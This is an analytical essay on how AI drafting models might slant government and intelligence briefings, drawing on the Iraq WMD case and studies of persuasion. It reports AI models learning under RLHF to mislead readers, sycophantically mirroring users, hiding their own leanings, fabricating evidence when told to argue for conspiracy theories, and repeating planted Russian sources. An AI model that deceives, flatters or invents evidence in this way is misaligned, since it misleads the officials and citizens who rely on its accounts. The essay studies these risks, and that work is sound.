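The White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2005) used these findings, along with similar ones from Butler and a Senate committee, to answer a Washington Post article. But the Post had written that no inquiry had yet examined whether officials mischaracterized the intelligence by omitting caveats and dissents. The findings the White House quoted were mostly about a different question, whether anyone had pressured the analysts. By contrast, the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents,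 argues in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that politicization was central, because without the drive for war even exaggerated estimates would have been an ordinary foreign policy problem.

The interviews in *Case Study* suggest that analysts could know which conclusions were welcome without being ordered to reach them. An Energy Department analyst reported no political pressure, but said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged dissenting ones. After the invasion, one of them concluded that Curveball had lied. He told the commission that his office director had accused him of "making waves", and that he was later asked to leave the centre.

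In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of the centre's analysts said that some managers with strong opinions made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic directorate.

In July 2026, Curlee described a harsher kind of pressure, writing that US intelligence officers were learning from a campaign of firings and clearance revocations that "silence is the only job security". The government has presented such measures as a remedy for politicization. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, cited the politicizing of intelligence as one of her grounds for revoking 37 clearances in August 2025. Curlee's charge is hard to test from documents, because an analyst who keeps quiet leaves no altered draft behind. For the same reason, an AI model that drafts briefings by summarising the agencies' reports can't restore a dissent that nobody wrote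 down.

### Does AI add anything new?

People distorted briefings long before language models existed. Dean Acheson wanted NSC-68 to bludgeon its readers in 1950, and officials have long added weak options to the lists they present so that one choice looks sensible. The Iraq briefs had overstated headlines, missing caveats and false corroboration. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that governments should improve how staff check papers and not worry about what wrote the first draft.

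The sceptic is right that the kinds of distortion are the same whether a person or an AI writes the briefing. Any argument that AI drafting is different must rest on its cost, its speed, the number of offices that share a slant, and how precisely someone can tune the drafter to its readers' reactions.

AI makes briefings easier to draft and to slant. Giannouris and colleagues could slant a model's summary just by assigning the model an employer with an aim. But people could already slant a briefing easily, for example by dropping "we assess" from a sentence. The bigger change is that AI makes it much easier to write twenty versions of a page and keep the most persuasive. There is no public evidence that government offices do this, so the prediction that they will produce more slanted papers is conjecture. Faster drafting could also help a sceptical office write a rebuttal that it previously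 had no time for.

**Speed.** The Iraq case gives little support to the worry that haste distorts briefings. The agencies usually take several months to write an NIE, but they wrote the one on Iraq in about three weeks, with one long meeting in place of several rounds of comment. Because of the rush, the government's committee of nuclear experts never met to discuss the aluminium tubes, and a meeting might at least have made the dispute clearer to readers. Even so, the commission concluded that the deadline did not substantially affect the judgments. Most of the fundamental errors were older than the NIE, and the normal, slower process had not caught them. A model can draft faster than a person, but nobody knows whether staff will use the time saved to check the draft or will send it sooner.

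Agencies can share errors even when people write their briefings. Western intelligence services appeared to agree about Iraq partly because they had exchanged reports, and even analysis, without revealing their sources. Several services could unknowingly rely on the same informant, which the commission described as "groupthink" on an international scale. The Energy and State departments still dissented on some points. If all agencies draft with the same model, their briefings may lean the same way even where their analysts disagree, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

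Evidence supports part of this argument. Offices across the Pentagon already use one AI portal, which offers models from only a few companies, and Stray found that models from different companies can share a slant on political questions. The claim that this leads to false agreement between agencies is still conjecture, and testing it would require comparing their papers. A common slant would at least be easier to correct than the separate habits of a hundred drafters, because one test could reveal it and one change to the model could reduce it everywhere.

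The best-supported difference between human and AI drafters is in the feedback they get. Human drafters also adjust to their readers, but they may get as little reaction as Nixon's staff did. Post-training can use many thousands of recorded preferences to adjust a model toward whatever the raters favour, including habits of wording that no rater could name. Developers already build commercial models this way.

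The use of AI briefings tuned to persuade senior officials is speculative. The people who rate answers for commercial models are not ministers or presidents, and there is no public sign that any agency trains a drafting model on its leaders' reactions. An agency would need little new data to start, because governments already record which recommendations a minister approved.

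## How a drafting model comes to favour impact over accuracy

An AI-assisted intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report had circulated across the military and identified the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an analyst had misidentified the material and notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

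This looks like a mistake rather than a draft tuned for impact, but a single report can't settle the question, because tuning shows up as repeated errors in the same direction. More is known about how a model could come to favour impact over accuracy. The bias can come from the drafter's request, training on readers' approval, a tendency to agree with the user, the model's own leanings, or documents that outsiders plant for it to read. Most of these can happen without anyone in the government wanting a slanted brief.

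### The drafter's request

The most direct way to get a one-sided draft is to ask for one. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 220 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. Each model was asked for the strongest good-faith argument for each side, in separate conversations. Two other models scored every reply from −4 to +4 for which side it backed and how strongly. On average, the request moved the score 3.87 points from the midpoint, out of a possible 4. None of the questions concerned national security, but an officer who asked one of these models for the case for or against a strike would probably get it at nearly full strength.

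In 99 percent of these arguments, the model also presented the view as its own. The officer who asked for the argument knows it is advocacy, but to a reader further up the chain it looks like a sincere recommendation.

An officer can also reveal a preferred answer without asking for advocacy, and official guidance makes this more likely. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Germany and Switzerland, found that guides and training for civil servants often advise adding context to a prompt, such as which minister the paper is for. The group's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* tested the effect by asking a model to act for a policy analyst answering emails from two German politicians' offices before a parliamentary hearing. The office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, favoured strong regulation of AI, while that of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU,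 worried about its costs. Both wanted to be "evidence-based" and to acknowledge uncertainties, and both asked which position the evidence "most strongly supports".

The model rated strong regulation as better supported in its reply to Esken's office, and caution about regulation as better supported in its reply to Merz's office. Both replies were labelled medium confidence, and neither office could tell from that label that the other had received the opposite answer.

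AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also stated different worries, so the test can't separate the effect of the name from that of the worries. The prompt also asked the model to be "maximally helpful to this recipient". In other trials, a similar change made no difference, or the model pointed out that the request presumed an answer. The example shows that a model can reverse its assessment of evidence to suit the recipient, but not how often this happens.

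Other details in a prompt can shift a model's assessment in ways an officer would not expect. In a second test, the same argument for nuclear power scored 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to a Swiss foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. The model gave the lower score because the argument contradicted the foundation's usual position. This is somewhat reasonable, since a surprising attribution may be false. But people often give extra weight to a statement that goes against its source's interests. If a hawkish ally reported that a threat had receded, a model that scores arguments this way might mark the report down when it deserved the most attention.

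A single officer can slant a paper, but someone who controls the standing instructions sent with every request to an office's AI system could slant all of the office's papers at once. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, a Schneier on Security piece about Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive in the US government, argues more broadly that the number and continuity of civil servants slow down any change a new president orders. If AI widely replaced them, it says, executives could "instantaneously alter the behavior of the government". At present, slanting all of a drafting office's papers would require a hundred people to go along with it, and some of them would object or leak.

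Outsiders can rarely see what officials ask AI models. After a request from the magazine *New Scientist*, the British government released seven prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had given ChatGPT. They were fairly simple, and included questions about which podcasts to appear on and what "digital inclusion" means. The government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". Outsiders therefore can't tell from the public record whether staff who draft briefings ask for a balanced account or a compelling case.

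### Training on readers' approval

A slanted request leaves a prompt that someone could inspect, but training can make a model favour impact over accuracy before an officer writes any prompt. This can happen even if the people who rate its drafts only slightly prefer confident prose.

Suppose half of a model's drafts include the caveat that a key report rests on one source. When readers compare a draft that has the caveat with one that lacks it, they prefer the one without it 55 percent of the time, perhaps because it reads better. The developer generates drafts in pairs, keeps the winner of each pair, and trains the model to reproduce the mix of winners. Half the pairs contain one draft of each kind, so the share of drafts without the caveat rises from 50 to 52.5 percent. If that share is *p*, each further round adds

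0.1 × *p* × (1 − *p*),

and after about 22 rounds nine drafts in ten lack the caveat. Throughout, readers choosing between the two kinds preferred the caveat 45 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and raters who valued caveats would push the model the other way, but the example shows how selection can turn a weak preference into a strong habit.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect under ordinary training with a reward model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Readers who could see the passage then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct.

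Training raised the readers' approval by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but barely changed how often the answers were right. Wen and colleagues separately examined the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With one reward model, readers accepted 41.0 percent of these wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after. With the other, which learned from votes on a public site where people compare chatbots, acceptance rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent.

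Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, so laziness doesn't explain the result. The mistakes in the arguments had become harder to spot. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and readers found its invented evidence more convincing. It also supported wrong answers with real quotations picked from the passage.

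In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead of predicted approval. It then answered more questions correctly, and its wrong answers misled readers far less often. The misleading answers therefore more likely came from what the training rewarded than from training as such. The experiment used a small model that is now several generations old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Its readers were short of time, as senior officials are, but they could check the source, which officials cannot.

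*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) moved closer to deliberate tuning by training two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles. Another AI model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between competing messages and explained their choices. El and Zou trained the writing models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments. A separate model then checked the messages for false or misleading content.

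The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The table uses the version with comments throughout, so each row compares the same model before and after the same training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
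|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content rose in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest increase nearly tripled the rate, adding about three misleading posts per hundred. Larger gains in approval didn't reliably come with larger losses in accuracy. Llama's sales pitches became much more popular with hardly any more misrepresentation, and its social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training on approval therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but nothing in the method protects it.

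Individual errors would be easy to miss in a briefing. One news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no number, but after training on comments, the model put the toll at 80. In a sales pitch for a watch case, the trained model added a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned. In both examples, the untrained model avoided the error by being vaguer, and training pushed it to add details the source text did not support.

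The simulated audience is an obvious weakness. El and Zou checked only one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This nearly matches the simulated figure, which is reassuring, but only for sales pitches. Other researchers have trained models directly to persuade people and found larger effects.

Models also drop most caveats when they move from analysis to advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models six business scenarios in which two things had happened together but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. A reply counted as cautious if the model acknowledged this, named a specific obstacle, such as a missing comparison group, and proposed a further check. Depending on the model, 91.7 to 100 percent of replies were cautious when the prompt asked for academic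 scrutiny, but only 6.7 to 18.3 percent were when it asked for practical help with the same figures. Among the practical prompts that asked for a recommendation or a rationale, 1 reply in 200 was cautious.

Foreign policy papers often contain similar evidence. If missile tests fell after a round of sanctions and a minister asks what to do next, recommending more sanctions assumes that the first round caused the fall. In Okumura's experiment, a one-line request to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" led the models to restore the missing caution in 71.4 to 100 percent of cases.

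Okumura suspects that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it can't test this. A simpler explanation is that asking for scrutiny prompts a model to add caveats, and asking for a recommendation does not. An officer would get the same overconfident page either way. Better instructions might be enough to fix it if the request is the cause, but if the cause is training, the officer might need a different model.

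This kind of tuning can happen without any official wanting it. Developers that want satisfied customers collect ratings and train on them, and governments then buy the resulting models. AlgorithmWatch reports that Redbox, the British government's own assistant, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025 but was being phased out by October, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The justice ministry arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants. Redbox also ran on commercial models, so British officials have been using systems shaped by other people's ratings from the start.

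An office could make its drafts favour impact over accuracy even more by reusing the prompts that produced its best-liked papers. Its staff would probably think of this as quality control.

People can remove caveats too, as US officials may have done when they set new tariffs in April 2025. After the announcement, observers noticed that the tariff formula matched the one several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks. AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, admits that nobody can prove a chatbot was the source.

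### Sycophancy

Okumura cites earlier research which found that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations above more accurate ones, so a model that learns from their ratings can also become sycophantic without anyone intending it.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo applies this worry to heads of government. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, an opinion article published in *Time* in November 2026, she warns that AI could amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". That apparent objectivity separates AI from an ordinary flatterer. A president knows that an ambitious deputy has reasons to agree and can discount the agreement, but has no such warning about a page that appears to come from an impartial reading of the evidence.

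The size of the risk depends heavily on the model. Besides asking for one-sided arguments, Pradhan and colleagues had a user mention a leaning and ask for help thinking a question through. On 50 public policy questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Ministral and Qwen, mostly followed the user's leaning. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. Grok 4.6 moved toward its own preferred side, which was the one it picked when the researchers made it choose. A leader who shared a hunch could therefore get support, a survey of both sides or an argument for the model's preferred side, depending on which company supplied the model.

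All six models responded less to the user's leaning when the user was facing the decision personally than when the user was describing someone else's. This counts somewhat against Yarhi-Milo's fear, since a leader with a real decision to make is closer to the first situation. But the drop averaged only half a point on the four-point scale, and the personal decisions in the test were the kind ordinary users face.

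A leader can receive a sycophantic answer from a model that only their staff use. When staff follow the advice to name the reader in the prompt, the model can tailor its answer to that reader. In AlgorithmWatch's test, the assessment matched the politician's office rather than the analyst typing the prompt.

Lawfare, a site about law and national security, has published a more hopeful view of presidential AI. On this view, presidents will inevitably use a dedicated model, because a president who did not would fall behind company chiefs and even subordinates, and AI would "surely" have improved the intelligence that reached President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, when the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island.

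"Surely" is too strong, because a model that read the same reports could have repeated the same low count. But the example does point to work where sycophancy should matter less, since a troop count can be checked against photographs and a president has little reason to prefer one number over another. In contrast, the president's advisers had strong opinions about whether Moscow would back down under pressure, no document contained the answer, and a model could have found material to support any of those opinions.

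Sycophancy can reach a leader without anyone wanting it, although leaders who enjoy agreement and staff who fear disagreement have little reason to complain about it. The best public evidence of exposure comes from Germany, where the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the model unstructured ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and repeats this four or five times. Because each round starts from his own reaction to the last, an assumption could seem more solid to him afterwards than when he first gave it to the model.

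It could also work well if the extra ideas include ones he would not have had. No transcripts are public, so outsiders can't judge. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister. Merz, now chancellor, has said he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its output "astonishing", down to specific wording. He did not name the tool.

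### The model's own leanings

A sycophantic model changes its drafts to suit the user. A model can also have its own leaning, which biases its drafts in the same direction whoever is asking. To find these leanings, Pradhan and colleagues first made each model choose a side on every question six times, balancing the order of the answers. They treated the side a model usually chose as its position, which describes its behaviour under one test and doesn't require it to believe anything.

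The next test was whether the side the model had chosen affected its replies to users who wanted help thinking. It criticised the user's view one-sidedly in 46 percent of replies when the user leaned toward the other side, compared with 16 percent when the user leaned toward the model's side. If the criticism had depended only on the merits of each question, the two figures would have been much closer.

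When users described someone else's decision, 31 percent of the replies criticised the user's position. Of these critical replies, 85 percent did not state any view as the model's own, so about a quarter of all replies to these users criticised their position without disclosing one. The 85 percent figure pools six quite different models, ranging from 58 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 100 percent for Muse Glimmer.

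A model's silence about a leaning matters only if it has one. A buyer who looked only at the advice Sonnet and Muse gave on public policy could not have told them apart, because both usually declined to give a verdict. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent.

The usual test for political bias, which compares a model's arguments for each side, would not have helped either, because all six models did almost perfectly on it. For the three models whose internal workings are open to researchers, Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it had chosen the side a user favoured. For Ministral, whose policy replies followed the user almost completely, the classifier was right 88 percent of the time, against a baseline of 53 percent. Pushing the internal signal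 the other way reversed the advice of two of the three models. So a model can have a leaning that its text doesn't show, and a different kind of request may bring it out.

The questions were in English, and none was about war or diplomacy. AI models judged all the replies. The tested models argued for their own side more than four times as strongly on moral dilemmas as on public policy. Whether to use force is partly a moral question, so the public policy results may understate the problem for a security brief.

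An AI's leanings can affect its analysis as well as its advice. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave identical data under different labels to four AI agents, which are models that can run their own calculations. In one task, the agents used 843 invented records of past conflicts, expert opinions and simulations to judge whether an attacker's chance of decisive success in 2028 was above 50 percent. The labels described China against Taiwan, Turkey against Cyprus, or an unnamed state against an unnamed island. Yang built the data so that the true probability was 58 percent in every version.

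Although the prompts favoured no conclusion, the agents gave the attacker a better chance when the labels named Turkey and Cyprus than when they named China and Taiwan. In a separate, earlier test, they had also rated an attack on Cyprus as more likely to succeed than one on Taiwan. The labels could affect the estimates because the agents had to decide how much to trust each kind of record in the data and which past conflicts were relevant.

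A medical version of the task shows how an expectation can affect a model's calculations. The records showed that an exposure caused cancer, but adjusting for certain things measured after the exposure hid the effect. Claude Opus 4.8 based its answer on this misleading adjustment in 6 percent of runs when the exposure was labelled alcohol, and in 66 percent when it was labelled COVID-19 vaccination. It also ran about four times as many further commands after finding the correct result for the vaccine, as if that result needed more checking. The pattern was weaker in the geopolitical task, so this is only suggestive evidence about intelligence work. A misleading number produced this way would be hard to challenge in a brief, because the calculation behind it would contain no arithmetical mistake.

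Using prior knowledge can be reasonable, and a good human analyst would take into account the differences between Cyprus and Taiwan. But the official doesn't know what the model has already taken into account. Suppose the official and the model both start with a 25 percent estimate that an attack will succeed, or odds of 1 to 3, and the new data are four times as likely if the attack would succeed as if it would fail. The correct odds are then 4 to 3, or 57 percent, and the model reports 57 percent. If the official takes this as what the data alone show and applies the same initial doubts again, the odds fall to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. The official then wrongly concludes that the attack will probably fail, because the initial estimate, though reasonable, was counted twice.

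Better design can reduce the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave largely the same yes-or-no answers under every label in the medical and geopolitical tasks, often because it applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results. When Yang made the medical instructions more explicit in two steps, the gap between GLM-5.2's alcohol and vaccine conclusions shrank from 88 percentage points to 72 and then 54, so most of it remained.

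Training can produce leanings that no developer intended, but a developer could also introduce them deliberately, and a government with influence over a supplier could ask for them. The Pentagon's portal already offers ChatGPT and Grok, two of the product families in the study by Pradhan and colleagues. The versions that officials use may behave differently from those in the study, and a staff officer has no easy way to find out whether they do.

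### Planted sources

Outsiders can slant a draft by publishing material for AI systems to find, without access to the model or the office that uses it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion article, describes 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions for its part in Russian influence operations. Bloomberg reviewed the documents in June 2026. The documents set out a plan called "Project 2026" for a network of reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that search engines and AI systems would treat as reliable. The network's subjects included the origins of the war in Ukraine and the role of NATO.

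How well this works is in dispute. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network about a third of the time. A study in the *Misinformation Review* the same year put the figure at around 5 percent and found little evidence that Russia had succeeded in "grooming" the models. The rate presumably depends heavily on which questions the testers ask. The Cipher Brief points out that the lower estimate came 14 months before the leak showed that Russia was deliberately targeting AI systems.

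For briefings, where the failures occur matters more than the average rate. The *Misinformation Review* researchers found them mostly in "data voids", subjects on which little reliable material exists. Staff are unlikely to need an AI summary of a well-known alliance, but they may well need one of an obscure militia or a border incident a few hours old, when there is little reliable reporting to counter planted stories. A 5 percent average could hide a much higher failure rate on such subjects.

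This kind of slant arises only if a foreign government wants it, and the leaked plans show that one does. The Cipher Brief article warns that future briefings may draw on polluted sources but gives no example of one that has. Tools that summarise open material, such as the CIA's Osiris, are the most exposed. Secret reporting is harder to reach, although Curveball planted false claims in it by talking to human intelligence officers. A model could summarise planted material accurately and in neutral language and still mislead the official. A reviewer who compared the draft with its sources would find that they agreed.

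## Measured persuasiveness of AI and its cost in accuracy

El and Zou tested their trained models mostly on a simulated audience, but other researchers have tested persuasive models on tens of thousands of people. Their experiments measure how much a model instructed to persuade can shift someone's views, and how many false claims it makes.

Most of these experiments share a design. Each participant rates agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The software then randomly assigns some participants to a conversation with a model that has instructions to argue for the statement. The rest form a control group, who have no such conversation or chat about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect, in percentage points, is

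average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

Subtracting the control group's change removes shifts that would have happened anyway, for instance because people think harder the second time they see a question. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, the persuaded group ends at 62 and the control group at 52. The effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 points. That average could come from everyone moving 10 points or from a fifth of the group moving 50, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten switched sides.

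### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, in areas that included foreign policy and national security. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's views by an average of 9.4 points across versions of the test.

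Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not reliably make them more persuasive. Another method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of mind, to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the open models' starting persuasive effect of 7.3 points.

The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 51 percent from post-training, probably comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of these models, which can run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o many times its size. Commercial models gained much less from the same method, about 0.6 points on a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference.

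A supplier's ordinary updates can increase persuasiveness more than deliberate tuning does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. By the study's estimate, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the frontier models of the day would gain only 3.2 points. An office's drafts could therefore become more persuasive after a routine update that nobody there requested.

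The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The experiments compared a basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", with prompts for particular strategies. The most effective prompt, asking the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a gain of 27 percent. Some techniques that campaigners favour did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values.

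Personalization made the model only slightly more persuasive. Giving it a participant's starting opinion and reasons, or training it on such details along with age, sex and party, added 0.4 points to a base of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. So naming the minister in a prompt probably does little to make a brief more persuasive, although AlgorithmWatch's test showed that it can change which conclusion the brief supports.

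The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Differences in density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 percent among the commercial models. These are correlations, because the experimenters varied the models and prompts and then counted the claims. A later experiment that limited how much a model could write had results consistent with this pattern.

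### The fall in accuracy

A second AI model with web search checked the 466,769 claims that the persuading models made and scored each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It scored 81 percent of the claims above 50, the cutoff for counting a claim as accurate.

Accuracy tended to fall when models were made more persuasive. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.2 points.

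Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, personalization and post-training would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, in the average version of the test.

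In absolute terms, someone who talked to the most persuasive version would hear nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also nearly sixteen accurate claims instead of about five. That might be a fair exchange for a voter forming a general opinion on housing policy, but it is a worse one for an official, who may act on a single claim, such as the number of brigades near a border.

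### AI against expert human persuaders

A briefing office that stopped using AI would go back to human drafters, so it matters how persuasive skilled people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert humans in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants discussed one of ten British policy positions without knowing whether they were arguing with a person or a model. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with instructions to provide information.

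| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had several advantages. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research beforehand, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

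The rows of the table do not all use the same baseline. The AI's 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters is based on combined AI results from several experiments, while its lead over coached debaters is based only on the AI that ran alongside them. When both leads are calculated the second way, coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters themselves improved by about one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

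When the researchers limited the AI models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Without those limits, the models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

This is good news for written briefings, because a one-page limit works much like the cap in that experiment. If AI's advantage comes from volume, a model may be no more persuasive than a skilled staff officer when both have one page. This is an inference, because the experiment limited speed as well as length and nobody has repeated it with documents. A one-page limit also wouldn't protect a minister who questions a model directly or receives a forty-page annex that a model wrote in a minute.

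Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The AI's advantage also extended from opinions to actual behaviour, though the stakes were small. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised 21 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 7 pence more.

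### When the conclusion is false

The political positions in these studies were mostly matters of opinion, so the results can't show whether a model is equally good at arguing for something untrue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. A model then argued for or against it. The study had no control group because, in earlier experiments, people who discussed an unrelated subject had barely changed their belief.

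The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two rows, the model was about as good at spreading a belief as at correcting it, and the normal safeguards made almost no difference. But very large changes of mind were more common toward the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

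Instructing the model to use only true claims cut the rise in belief by more than half and barely reduced its ability to debunk theories. Part of the drop came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Participants in those conversations became 14 points less convinced of the theory.

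In the other 85 percent, the model did as it was told, kept mostly to true claims, and still raised belief by about 8 points. (That figure follows from the overall average, since 0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 is about 4.5.) By this rough arithmetic, a little over half of the instruction's benefit came from weaker arguments and the rest from refusals. Telling a model to be truthful therefore helps most when it leads the model to drop the assignment.

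Costello and colleagues call what remains "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. The border example misleads in the same way, by selecting true facts.

A fourth experiment gave newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 23, 21 and 16 points respectively. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false, compared with 41 percent for Claude, 82 percent for Grok and 89 percent for Gemini. Among the three models that complied, Claude raised belief the most and had the lowest rate of false claims. There is no sign in these results that more lying means more persuasion, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

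The induced beliefs were easy to reverse. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims immediately afterwards, participants ended up less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. An official would get such a correction only if someone else noticed the error.

### Whether the cost is inevitable

Most of the evidence suggests that false claims are not what makes models persuasive, so tuning for persuasion would not necessarily push a model toward them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect on persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims.

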